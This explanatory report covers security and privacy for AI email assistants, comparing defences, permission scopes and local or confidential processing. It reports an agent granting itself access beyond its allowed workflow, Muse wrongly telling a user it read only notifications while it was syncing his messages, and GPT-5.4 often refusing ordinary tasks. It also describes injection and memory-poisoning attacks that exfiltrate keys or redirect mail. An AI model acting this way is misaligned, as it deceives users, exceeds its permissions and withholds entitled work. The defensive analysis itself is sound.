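Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it covers any change. Read literally, it means an assistant that reads strangers' mail would need supervision to archive a newsletter. Meta's own example restricts only sending, which makes sense for most harmless changes. But an attacker could also benefit from a change inside the mailbox, such as archiving the bank's fraud warning.

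Meta doesn't claim that the rule protects against the agent's own mistakes, and warns that a user may confirm a dangerous action without looking.

### Approved recipients and session limits

A program outside the model can check every address against a list of approved recipients before the connector sends anything, so a message to an unlisted address fails even if the model obeys an attacker's instruction to send it. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body for AI safety and security, suggests this limit for email agents, along with letting them read only trusted senders' mail or only part of the inbox. The list must also cover invitations and shared files. The assistant must not be able to add names to it, so the owner's contacts are a poor choice of list if the assistant can create contacts.

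The list doesn't help when the wrong recipient is on it, as Nora's architect, Anna Berger, would be.

Lists of approved websites have a similar weakness. Anthropic describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, which was allowed to contact Anthropic's own service because it needs that service to work. A malicious file in the owner's folder could make Claude upload her other files to the attacker's account there, because Cowork checked the destination but not whose account received the files. It now rejects requests that don't carry its own session's credentials. Anthropic concluded that approving a site means approving everything a program can do there. An owner who approves a file-sharing service for her own documents may also be approving uploads to anyone else's account on it.

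Some developers limit web requests by preventing agents from automatically loading addresses that aren't already in a public index, according to the Frontier Model Forum. An address containing someone's private data would be new, so it wouldn't be in the index. This check would presumably also block some legitimate private links, such as a booking confirmation. Gemini Spark restricts its browsing to sites relevant to the task and is designed to ask before submitting a form, but Google notes that Gemini can choose the sites itself.

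Limits on destinations also help when the attacker deceives the owner instead of the model. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. Claude read the employee's cloud access keys and sent them to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from Claude's own user, so there was nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says only limits on Claude's environment would have worked, either by blocking the transmission or by keeping the keys out of Claude's reach.

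A stricter limit applies once the assistant has read private or untrusted material. The program, which records what the assistant reads, then refuses all outgoing calls or asks the owner about each one, as the session guard in Waghmare and Sufi's study did. This works well for web research, but in an inbox the owner would have to approve every reply, because the assistant must read a message before answering it.

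Starting a new session for the sending step avoids the block, but the new session needs some account of what the first one found. If the first session writes a summary, that summary may contain the attacker's text.

### CaMeL, which separates reading from acting

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, passes individual pieces of information from the reading part to the acting part without passing on instructions. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan. Suppose Nora asks it to "send Anna Berg the delivery date from the timber supplier's latest email":

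1. The privileged model receives Nora's request but none of her mail. It writes a plan as a short computer program, which finds the email, extracts the date, looks up Anna's address and sends her the date.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and calls the mail tools.
3. The quarantined model reads the supplier's email and returns the date. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Here, the date comes from the supplier's email and the address from Nora's contacts.
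5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the tool, the values and their tags against a policy, which allows or denies the call.

If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward Nora's contracts, it may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything. The privileged model never receives the instruction. The protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack.

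Steps 4 and 5 cover cases where the plan is right but a value in it is wrong. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that separating the two models may not stop an attacker from changing the data in a correctly chosen call. If Nora had asked for a reply to "the address in the email", the attacker could have supplied the address. A policy can refuse to send private material to an address taken from that email. A simple permission to send email can't distinguish addresses by where they came from, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a planted instruction could then leak data in a plausible-looking message.

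CaMeL can't check whether a value is true. A dishonest supplier could still give a false delivery date, and Nora's assistant would pass it on to Anna.

#### Results and lost tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark that Waghmare and Sufi also used, and completed about as many tasks as before. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) later compared ten defences on five models in *AutoDojo*, using attacks that another model rewrote after seeing which earlier ones had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks when there was no attack.

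The comparison is useful because every defence faced the same tasks. Some of the researchers also built ROPE, a rival defence in the test, so the comparison isn't quite neutral. It also left out AgentDojo's office tasks, the closest to an inbox, so the defences could hamper a mail assistant more or less than these results suggest.

CaMeL is likely to fail on tasks whose steps depend on what the mail says, because its privileged model has to write the plan before anyone has read the mail. It can plan to "draft a reply to each urgent message", but if one message asks for a meeting and another for a signed form, the plan must already cover both. A request such as "do everything on my to-do list" is harder, because the plan depends entirely on the list.

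The plan also has to process a tool's results without an example of them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that this worked reasonably well only once every tool description included the format of the results. The paper treats adding the formats as a modest, one-time job, but it may be harder for an owner who connects tools from many makers.

An owner should hesitate to delegate some of the lost tasks anyway. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three groups by how much of the action they left to outside content. Against GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the request left the whole action open, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the two more specific groups. A request like "Answer anything urgent" leaves a lot open, so it is both hard for CaMeL to handle and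 risky without CaMeL.

Filters that look for suspicious text did worse against attackers who adapted. PIGuard, for example, stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. With PIGuard, the agent also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filter removed harmless text that the agent needed.

AgentDojo's scores for usefulness under attack can make a defence look worse than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a task in which the agent has to pay a bill, but the attack replaces the bill's contents, so no agent could finish the job. This flaw doesn't explain CaMeL's losses in the *AutoDojo* comparison, which came from runs without an attack.

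Later work has tried to make CaMeL's guarantees easier to check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that plans written in Python, even a restricted version, are hard to analyse in advance. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to verify plans before they run. These guarantees still depend on the policy. If Nora's policy lets everyone in her contacts read everything, CaMeL will follow that policy and allow a disclosure she would have refused.

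### How often attacks succeed

Most assistants still rely partly on the model to ignore planted instructions. In March and April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition to test how well models do this, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 of these attempts succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Instructions planted in outside material such as documents succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Every model failed at least once on every type of harmful behaviour tested.

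Results have since improved a great deal. The Decoder reported that a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports success rates of about 0.1% on single attempts and 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts. Schneier (2026) quotes July 2026 results for Opus 5 and its competitors in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

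| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not given | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Not given | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |

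The last four rows use a newer benchmark, so Opus 5's 0.2% doesn't mean it is worse than Opus 4.7. According to TechFeed, the new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced the old one because Claude models already had nearly perfect scores. Anthropic helped develop the new benchmark, along with Gray Swan and the British and US government AI testing institutes.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of planted ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). These rates are consistent with the 20.0% in the table, which allows 15 attempts and comes from a different set of attacks. The best result is for web browsing, where attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.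 The same article notes that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

A stranger can email an owner's assistant as often as he likes, at almost no cost, so a 0.2% success rate is less reassuring than it would be if attacks were rare. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. The measured figure is 2.0%, probably because some attacks work repeatedly while others never do.

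An attacker can also write to many people once instead of to one person many times. If he sends the same email to a million people who use the same assistant, a 0.2% success rate means it would work on 2,000 of them on average. The actual number could be close to zero or far higher, because the assistants all run the same model and tend to react alike. The benchmark uses attacks chosen because they work in many situations, so ordinary spam should do worse. An attacker doesn't need to know in advance which message will work, because each success sends him the stolen data.

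### Text planted in long-term memory

Many assistants save notes about their owner and reload them in later sessions. This undermines limits that apply to a single session. An assistant might read a stranger's email on Monday, when it can't send anything, and save a false statement from it. On Thursday it starts a new session with permission to send, and loads the false statement into its context window as part of its own memory.

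*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested attacks that plant text in an agent's long-term memory, using five agent designs and four language models. In one example, an email falsely claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the claim, and when the owner later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. On average, the planted text reached memory in about 98% of attempts, and the assistant later retrieved it and acted on it in about 60%. The missing safeguard was a check on what the assistant could save from untrusted sources.

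These agents tend to store every interaction, and a good assistant should remember a changed address, which helps explain the 98% figure. The claim also doesn't have to look like an instruction, so a filter for suspicious commands may miss it.

Torres and colleagues propose a stricter policy for saving notes and a check on each note when the assistant retrieves it. They report that combining these defences greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness, though they were testing their own defences. Anthropic expects checks at the start of a session to become more common.

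A list of approved recipients would stop the message to the false address, as long as the assistant can't update the list from its memory. Storing the source of each note would also help, because the assistant could then treat a note marked "from an email by an unknown sender" as untrusted text in every later session, instead of as something the owner had said.

### Leaks without an attacker

An assistant can also reveal too much when it writes to the right person for a legitimate reason. For example, an owner might ask it to explain to her manager why she will miss a meeting, and it might mention the fertility clinic appointment in her calendar. No attacker is involved, and limits on destinations would not help because the manager is an approved recipient.

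The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. It defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who is involved, who receives the information, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. The owner's appointment is appropriate information for her doctor or partner but not for her manager. A list of "sensitive" topics can't determine which flows are appropriate, because the same fact can be fine in one message and harmful in another.

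*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces AgentCIBench, a benchmark based on this theory. Its 117 scenarios use invented data in six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each scenario has a recipient, some items the agent must share and others it must withhold. The request is vague in 75 scenarios, the information is appropriate for some recipients but not this one in 24, and the private items are next to the ones the agent needs in 18.

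Fifteen agents leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of runs on average, and 12 of them leaked in more than half. Four of them show how differently agents can behave:

| Model | Shared everything required | Leaked something | Refused or avoided the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
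| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including the information the recipient needed and the worst at leaving out other information, as you'd expect from an agent that sends nearly everything. GPT-5.4 leaked little, partly because it often didn't do the task.

These percentages come from scenarios that Goel and Gurevych found by using an automated search for cases where other agents leaked, so they don't predict how often an assistant will over-share in daily use. Goel and Gurevych recommend using the results only to compare models. They also ran two agents in working versions of the apps, where Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message or other output. That rate is higher than in the main test, but it comes from very few runs.

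Some of the benchmark's judgements are debatable. In one run, the user asked Claude to check her to-do list and send a contact "the remaining" items for a status update. Claude sent all 12 unfinished items, and the benchmark counted four as leaks, including those about the vet and the dry-cleaner. A person might well have left those out, but Claude did what the request literally said. In another run, an agent put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague, which is much harder to defend.

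A simple instruction to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing reduced leaks across three models from 51.7% to 16.2% of the runs in which the agents attempted the task. It also raised the share of runs that included all the required information from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate model that removed private details from finished messages did much worse. It reduced leaks, but the share of messages with all the required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the model had no way to identify which details the task required.

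An instruction works better here than against prompt injection, because nobody is trying to make the model ignore it. Owners can also make more specific requests. "Tell my manager which of the three reports are finished" gives the assistant much less reason to look through the calendar than "send my manager a status update".

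## What does keeping data local protect, and what does it leave exposed?

The leaks described so far went to an attacker or to the wrong recipient. The companies that run an assistant and its model may also be able to read the owner's data, and keeping data local is a way to prevent that. But "local" can refer to where the files are, where the assistant's program runs, where the model runs, or where the program keeps its logs and memory. An assistant can be local in one of these respects and remote in the others.

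### One email, four arrangements

Suppose a clinic emails an owner her test results, and she uses her laptop to ask her assistant for a one-sentence summary. Her mail provider already has a copy of the email. Where the assistant's program and model run determines who else gets one.

| Arrangement | What the summary sends out of the laptop | Who else can read the email |
|---|---|---|
| Program and model on the laptop | Nothing | Nobody |
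| Program on the laptop, ordinary remote model | The email, the request and everything else in the context window | The company that runs the model |
| Program on the laptop, model in a confidential cloud | The same text, encrypted for one protected server | Nobody, if the server works as designed |
| Program and model in an ordinary cloud | Only the request | The companies that run the program and the model |

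Of the three arrangements with a remote model, the one that runs entirely in the cloud is less private than it looks. It sends the least data from the laptop because the program fetches the email directly from the mail provider.

Logs and memory can be stored in yet another place. If the assistant saves a note that the owner is waiting for a second biopsy, that note may remain after the email is deleted. The model's provider may also keep a record of the request.

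Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as designed to run locally on the owner's computer. But it needs a model, and if the owner connects it to a remote one, the text of her mail goes to that model's provider. OpenClaw resends the session's accumulated text each time the model takes a step, so an email from early in a session can leave the computer many times.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

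Apple runs smaller models on its own devices and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a server system it introduced in 2024. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists its five requirements, which mean roughly the following:

- Stateless computation: the server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the system itself enforces the protections, so they don't depend on a company policy.
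- No privileged runtime access: administrators have no special way into a running server.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one person's data without attacking the whole system.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check which software the servers run.

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. According to Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google’s cloud*, the new servers use confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a program's data from whoever owns the machine. Before sending a request, the user's device checks signed proof of what software the server is running. If the software is approved, the device encrypts the request so that only the protected part of that server can read it. The server runs the model there, encrypts the answer and discards the rest.

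The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), finds Apple's description of the expanded system vague but thinks the system is probably good enough to keep Apple and Google from reading the data. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* is more cautious, noting that until outsiders can inspect the system, its security rests largely on Apple's word. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple planned to publish an updated security guide later in the year.

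A confidential cloud protects data while the model works on it, but not data the assistant then sends elsewhere. Green imagines an assistant arranging a business dinner for six. It has read the owner's messages, which show that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan peppercorn and is having an affair. To find a restaurant, it might pass thirty facts about the guests to an ordinary search engine or chatbot, even if the confidential cloud works perfectly. For the same reason, an attacker could still use prompt injection to make the assistant send out private data.

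Green's dinner example is hypothetical. One reader replied, without giving a source, that Apple's models have no access to the public internet. That would prevent this leak, but the assistant would then need another way to book the table.

### Gemini Spark's remote machines

Spark can use the owner's Chrome browser or a browser on a remote computer, and it can also run code remotely. Between sessions, Google saves files from the remote computer and data from the remote browser, including cookies that keep the owner signed in to websites. A thief who obtained those cookies might be able to use the owner's accounts without a password.

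The owner can delete both kinds of data in Spark's settings, and Google suggests doing so after sensitive sessions. Turning Spark off also deletes them, but leaves her tasks, conversations and any files Spark created. Even if she chooses the local browser, the work may not stay on her computer, because Spark may continue in the remote browser if she closes her laptop before it has finished.

Google's *Android's Agentic Future* lists Private Compute Core and Private AI Compute among the protections for background data processed by features such as Magic Cue. These protections may not cover Spark's remote machines.

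### Muse's virtual machine

Muse gives each user a virtual machine (VM), which behaves like a separate computer but shares physical hardware with other VMs. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) calls this VM the "system of record" for everything the user puts into Muse. But Muse sends "limited data" out of the VM to run the model and to report on how the system is working.

XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) says that the browser may also run outside the VM. It reports that an independent examination of one VM found two virtual processors and about 8 GB of memory. That is enough for ordinary programs but far too little for a large language model.

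Separate VMs are supposed to keep each user's agent away from other users' data. Multiplayer.it's *Corsa contro il tempo per un bug da 300.000 dollari*, citing 404 Media, reports that Meta was still fixing flaws in this isolation shortly before launch. Even perfect isolation between users wouldn't keep Meta out, since the VMs run on its servers. In October 2026, The Blaze's *This cute new personal assistant can help run your life* pointed out that Meta could technically read users' conversations with Muse.

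According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), the company doesn't share the conversations with its advertising systems. It uses interactions to improve its AI unless the user turns that setting off, but it first removes certain details, such as names and phone numbers, and excludes interactions containing private messages such as emails. Green describes the aim of cryptography as replacing "I promise not to look" with "I can't", but these limits are promises that users have to trust Meta to keep.

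When Meta launched Muse in September, it promised to add a Confidential VM "later this year". This stronger protection would encrypt users' data and conversations "with a key only they hold", so even Meta couldn't access them. There is no sign that it has shipped, and Meta's UK announcement in November doesn't mention it.

Encrypting the VM wouldn't be enough. If the model still runs on other machines, those would need similar protection, because they have to process readable text. Meta would also need a way for Muse to work overnight without the owner there to unlock the VM.

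### When the assistant can reach every application

Running an assistant on the owner's computer can keep data away from the assistant's maker, but it may also give the assistant access to more data. A Gmail connector reaches only Gmail, while a program on a laptop may be able to reach every application there, depending on its permissions.

Muse runs in the cloud, but it raises this problem too because it also has apps on users' devices. In September, *Inc.* columnist Jason Aten was discussing the new iPhone in Apple's Messages app when Muse suggested turning the conversation into an article. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Muse told him that it had read only notifications and couldn't access his chat history. Aten then found that it was syncing his Mac's Messages database and had reached row 187,462. He said he hadn't granted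 the full disk access Muse should have needed, and it was unclear how it reached the database.

Aten had installed Muse on a Mac mini he used for testing agents. A spare computer offers little protection if it holds the owner's real messages.

On 18 November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* described a similar case involving Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Muse had reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's Signal message, although she said she hadn't given it access to other apps. Reuters worked with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to see whether they could reproduce this. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, the result depended on the device:

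- On an Android phone, Muse took the text from notifications.
- On a Mac, it used screenshots and accessibility tools, which Apple built for people with disabilities.
- An iPhone blocked the requests.

Muse hadn't broken Signal's encryption. Shivam explains in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* that end-to-end encryption protects a message between the sender's device and the recipient's. The app must then decrypt the message to display it, and another program with the right permissions can read it. According to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026), Signal said that agents on a Mac could then reproduce the chats in the Muse app, outside Signal's protection.

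Meta called the cases Reuters found "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. The disagreement is partly about what users have agreed to when they tap "Allow". Permission to read notifications covers any Signal message that appears in one, but users may not have thought of Signal when they gave it. Another Meta employee said this permission was on by default on Android, whereas Google said users must deliberately grant it.

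The testers told Muse to read the messages, so the tests show that it could, but not how often it does so unasked. The employee's unexpected reminder is better evidence of unprompted reading, but it is a single case.

Reuters also reported that Muse sent one employee two bank balances, although he said he had never discussed banking with it. Meta said many such messages were hallucinations, meaning the model had made up the contents. Reuters couldn't establish whether the figures were anyone's real balances. If they were, Muse had failed to keep its users' data separate.

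Two days after the Reuters report, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker (2026), announced new restrictions on AI agents in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*. Signal now blocks screenshots by default on iOS 27, and on Android when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. These restrictions mainly target Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini and wouldn't have stopped Muse in either of the successful tests. Blocking screenshots doesn't hide notifications, and Signal had no equivalent protection for Macs.

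Whittaker doesn't consider confidential computing a full solution, because it leaves Apple, Google and Microsoft in control of how much privacy users get. She asks those companies for a simple way to exclude an app from AI access altogether.

Apple had already tightened access to the Mac's accessibility tools in a test version of macOS on 16 November. Reuters says the change effectively blocked the method Muse had used. But IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that existing permissions stay in effect, so an owner who set up Muse earlier should check what she allowed. On Android, she can hide message text in notifications or turn off Muse's access to them.

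Keeping data local doesn't protect an owner's messages on other people's devices, as Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* notes. Freedom of the Press Foundation makes a similar point about ChatGPT and iMessage. Even if an owner keeps everything on her laptop, a friend's assistant may send their conversation to the cloud.

### What local processing costs

A model that fits on a phone or laptop is usually weaker than the best remote ones. Help Net Security says PCC handles work that Apple's on-device models can't. CIO Dive reports that the Google version supports demanding tasks such as "agentic tool use and complex reasoning", both of which a personal assistant needs.

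A model that runs on a phone has to be much smaller than the largest models. Scientific American cites a Bloomberg report that Apple's largest new model derives from a version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Storing that many parameters takes about 600 GB even at four bits each, far more memory than a phone has. The difference in size doesn't show how many more mistakes a small model would make with someone's mail. It might summarise the clinic's email well but fail to plan a trip from twenty messages. It might also be easier to trick with a planted instruction, which would undo some of the privacy gained by running it locally.

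A local assistant also stops working when its computer is off. Spark needs the owner's device to stay awake while it uses her Chrome browser, whereas Muse can continue in the cloud after she closes the app. She could leave a spare computer running, but she would have to maintain and secure it herself.

Data is harder to recover if the only copy was on a lost laptop. William Baude got his lecture notes back because Dropbox still had them. An owner can encrypt a backup before uploading it so the storage company can't read it, but if she loses the key, nobody can restore the files. Meta's Confidential VM would presumably have the same drawback.

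### Giving the assistant less to read and keep

Owners who don't accept these drawbacks can get part of the benefit from data minimisation, which means using only the data a task needs and keeping it no longer than necessary.

An assistant clearing an inbox of forty messages can first fetch only the headers (sender, subject and date). If these are enough to identify 28 newsletters, the assistant only has to open the other 12. It can also leave out attachments and quoted threads unless it needs them. The model's provider then receives less private text, and fewer instructions from strangers reach the model, although a subject line can contain one too. The context window also fills more slowly, so compaction is less likely to remove an instruction like Summer Yue's.

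However, the assistant can misjudge a message if it reads only the headers. The electricity bill that it mistook for advertising might have the subject "News about your account" and mention the payment due only in the body. The assistant should therefore open any message from a company the owner pays before archiving it.

Meta describes a similar approach for Muse. Muse can look for important messages in a connected email account, and it downloads the whole inbox only if the user asks. It also ignores one-time codes and password-reset links, which inconveniences the user very little and covers some of the messages a thief would most want.

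How much an assistant stores depends partly on how its memory works. Green compares an assistant that searches old messages when it needs a fact with one that reads everything as it arrives and saves whatever might be useful. The second can need less computing, but it creates a collection of the owner's secrets. Muse's users can edit its memory, tell it to forget a person or topic, or delete everything. Few people are likely to do this regularly, so it would help if saved facts expired automatically. An assistant never needs to save Mike's affair, and it could keep his allergy in memory only until the dinner is over.

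Storing less data can conflict with keeping the log that makes archiving reversible. But the log needs to record only each message's identifier and previous folder. It can leave out the subject and text, which are still in the mailbox.

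## Where should the rules be enforced?

The rule "never send without asking" can be an instruction the owner types, a behavior the developer trains into the model, or a connector with no tool for sending. The mail service or a separate checking program (a gatekeeper) can also enforce it outside the prompt, model and connector. The rule's strength depends on whether it still holds when the model loses track of it, misinterprets the owner or follows an attacker's instructions.

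### One rule in four places

A typed instruction is the easiest kind of rule to write, but it is also the most easily lost, because it can drop out of the context window during compaction, as Summer Yue believes hers did. The model can also misapply a rule that is still in its context. If the owner says "tell Anna Thursday is fine", the model has to decide whether the owner has approved sending an email or only asked for a draft. A stranger's email can also claim that the owner has already approved a reply, and the model may treat that claim as true.

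Training survives compaction because it changes the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers training agents to prioritize security, or defining which instructions take precedence when a third party's text conflicts with the maker's. A model trained this way will usually ask before sending, even if nobody reminds it. But the maker trains one model for millions of people and can't build in one owner's wish to see every draft. An update could also make the model less likely to ask, even if the owner changes nothing.

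The model can't send email through a connector that has no sending tool, even if it fails to follow the rule. This works only if the assistant has no other way into the account. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test agent whose job was to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. An assistant that can run commands, or use a browser where the owner is signed in, could bypass a mail connector in the same way. Muse can write new connectors for itself, according to Sheasha, so a fixed list of tools can't cover everything it might do.

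A limit on the account's permissions holds even if the connector is faulty or someone steals the access token, because the token doesn't grant permission to send email.

| Where the rule is | The model forgets it | The model misreads the owner | An attacker deceives the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's instruction | The email may go out | The email may go out | The email may go out |
| Model's training | The model usually still asks | The email goes out if the model thinks the owner has agreed | The model usually refuses |
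| Connector without a sending tool | The connector can't send | The connector can't send | The connector can't send, but other routes may be open |
| Account without permission to send | The service refuses | The service refuses | The service refuses |
| Gatekeeper | It blocks the email or asks the owner | It asks, and the owner has to notice the mistake | It blocks or asks, unless the attacker deceives it too |

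The Frontier Model Forum calls model failures probabilistic, meaning that the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Limits on tools and on the agent's surroundings can be deterministic, so the same call always gets the same answer, whatever the model has read. The Forum recommends such limits, but they are usually crude. For example, a mail service that blocks all sending also blocks the email the owner wanted sent.

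### What Gmail's scopes allow

Account permissions are the strongest of these protections, so it matters whether a mail service offers the right ones. Google publishes a list of scopes for Gmail. The main ones allow the following:

| Scope | Read mail | Label mail | Draft | Send | Permanently delete mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Headers and labels only | No | No | No | No |
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
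| gmail.labels | No | Only creates and edits the labels themselves | No | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| gmail.compose | Drafts only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| mail.google.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No Gmail scope lets a program draft emails without also letting it send them. Google describes gmail.compose as permission to "manage drafts and send emails", and a narrower scope for Gmail add-ons also combines the two. A program can, however, get permission to send without being able to read or draft anything.

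Even an assistant that only sorts mail has this problem. Gmail archives a message by removing its inbox label, and changing labels requires the gmail.modify scope, which also allows sending. So an owner who only wants her mail sorted has to give the assistant's maker a token that can send email in her name.

Google lets an owner rule out permanent deletion by withholding the mail.google.com permission, the only one that allows a program to bypass the trash. Google tells developers to request it only if their program needs to do that. An assistant with the gmail.modify permission can still put messages in the trash.

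Google also ranks scopes by how closely it examines the programs that request them. It puts gmail.send in the middle category, "sensitive", and gmail.readonly in the strictest, "restricted". A developer who stores restricted data on a server, or sends it through one, has to pass a security assessment. The ranking makes sense for protecting private data, but it is a poor guide to which mistakes an owner can undo.

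A draft-only assistant for Gmail therefore depends on its connector, which holds a token that could send email but gives the model no tool for sending, only one for drafting. The owner has to trust that the connector has no flaw and that its developer won't add a sending tool later, as Anthropic did in August. Anthropic warns users of its connector directory that it can't verify developers' tools "won't change".

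### Microsoft's separate permission to send

Programs reach Outlook mail through Microsoft Graph, which has separate permissions for writing and sending. According to its reference page, the *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission lets a program create, read, update and delete mail in a work or school account but "does not include permission to send mail". Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* explains that sending requires Mail.Send, or Mail.Send.Shared for messages sent on another user's behalf. If an assistant has permission to write but not to send, and a planted instruction makes it try to email the owner's contracts to a stranger, Microsoft's servers refuse the request.

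The weakness of Microsoft Graph is that its permission for drafting email also allows deletion, so an Outlook assistant that writes drafts can be blocked from sending email but not from deleting it. In Gmail, a drafting assistant can be blocked from permanently deleting email, but not from sending it.

The write permission has also allowed a program to change mail that has already arrived, so an assistant could alter the account number in a stored invoice. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) says that from 31 December 2026, programs will need a new permission, which an administrator has to approve, to change the subject, body or recipients of any message that isn't a draft. The ordinary permission will still let them edit drafts. The new permission doesn't include sending either, according to *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*.

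Separate permissions for writing and sending mail help only if the assistant's maker uses them. In *Why is Mail.ReadWrite required for sending emails via Microsoft Graph API?*, a post on the forum of Nylas, a company that connects other firms' software to mail services, a developer named Dishant reported that he couldn't send email until he added the write permission as well. He suspected that Nylas was creating a draft before each send. Mail permissions also don't cover calendars, so an assistant that can't send email may still be able to send invitations.

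### A gatekeeper outside the model

Google's and Microsoft's sending permissions don't distinguish one recipient from another. A gatekeeper can, because it examines each action. CaMeL's interpreter is one example.

Meta built Muse on the assumption that an attacker may already be influencing the agent. According to Sheasha, Muse's virtual machine has two separate parts. One contains the agent, its files and the programs it runs. Even full administrator rights there give it no such rights over the rest of the machine. The security services run in the other part. When Muse wants to do something outside the machine, it goes through these steps, according to Meta and press accounts of the design:

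1. Muse proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. Sentinel, the separate agent that controls Muse's access to the internet, looks for an existing permission that covers it, as SiliconANGLE describes.
3. Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.
4. If the action needs approval, Sentinel asks the user. The request doesn't have to pass through the model that wants to act.
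5. If the action needs a password, the system takes it from a secure store without showing it to the model.

Step 4 matters because a deceived model could otherwise describe a harmful action as harmless, or report an approval that the user never gave. Claude Duet works similarly. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), the approval card shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, and text that the agent reads can't be used to answer it. A second automated check, also outside the model, assesses whether the action matches what the user wanted. Duet refuses some actions even with approval, including trading securities and moving money between bank accounts.

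With Duet, a separate service adds the access token to each request after the request has left the agent's workspace, so a planted instruction can't make the model reveal the token. The instruction can still make the model misuse its access, because a request to forward a contract carries a valid token whether or not the owner wanted the contract forwarded. Anthropic also warns that criminals could copy Duet's password form and ask the owner for the password directly.

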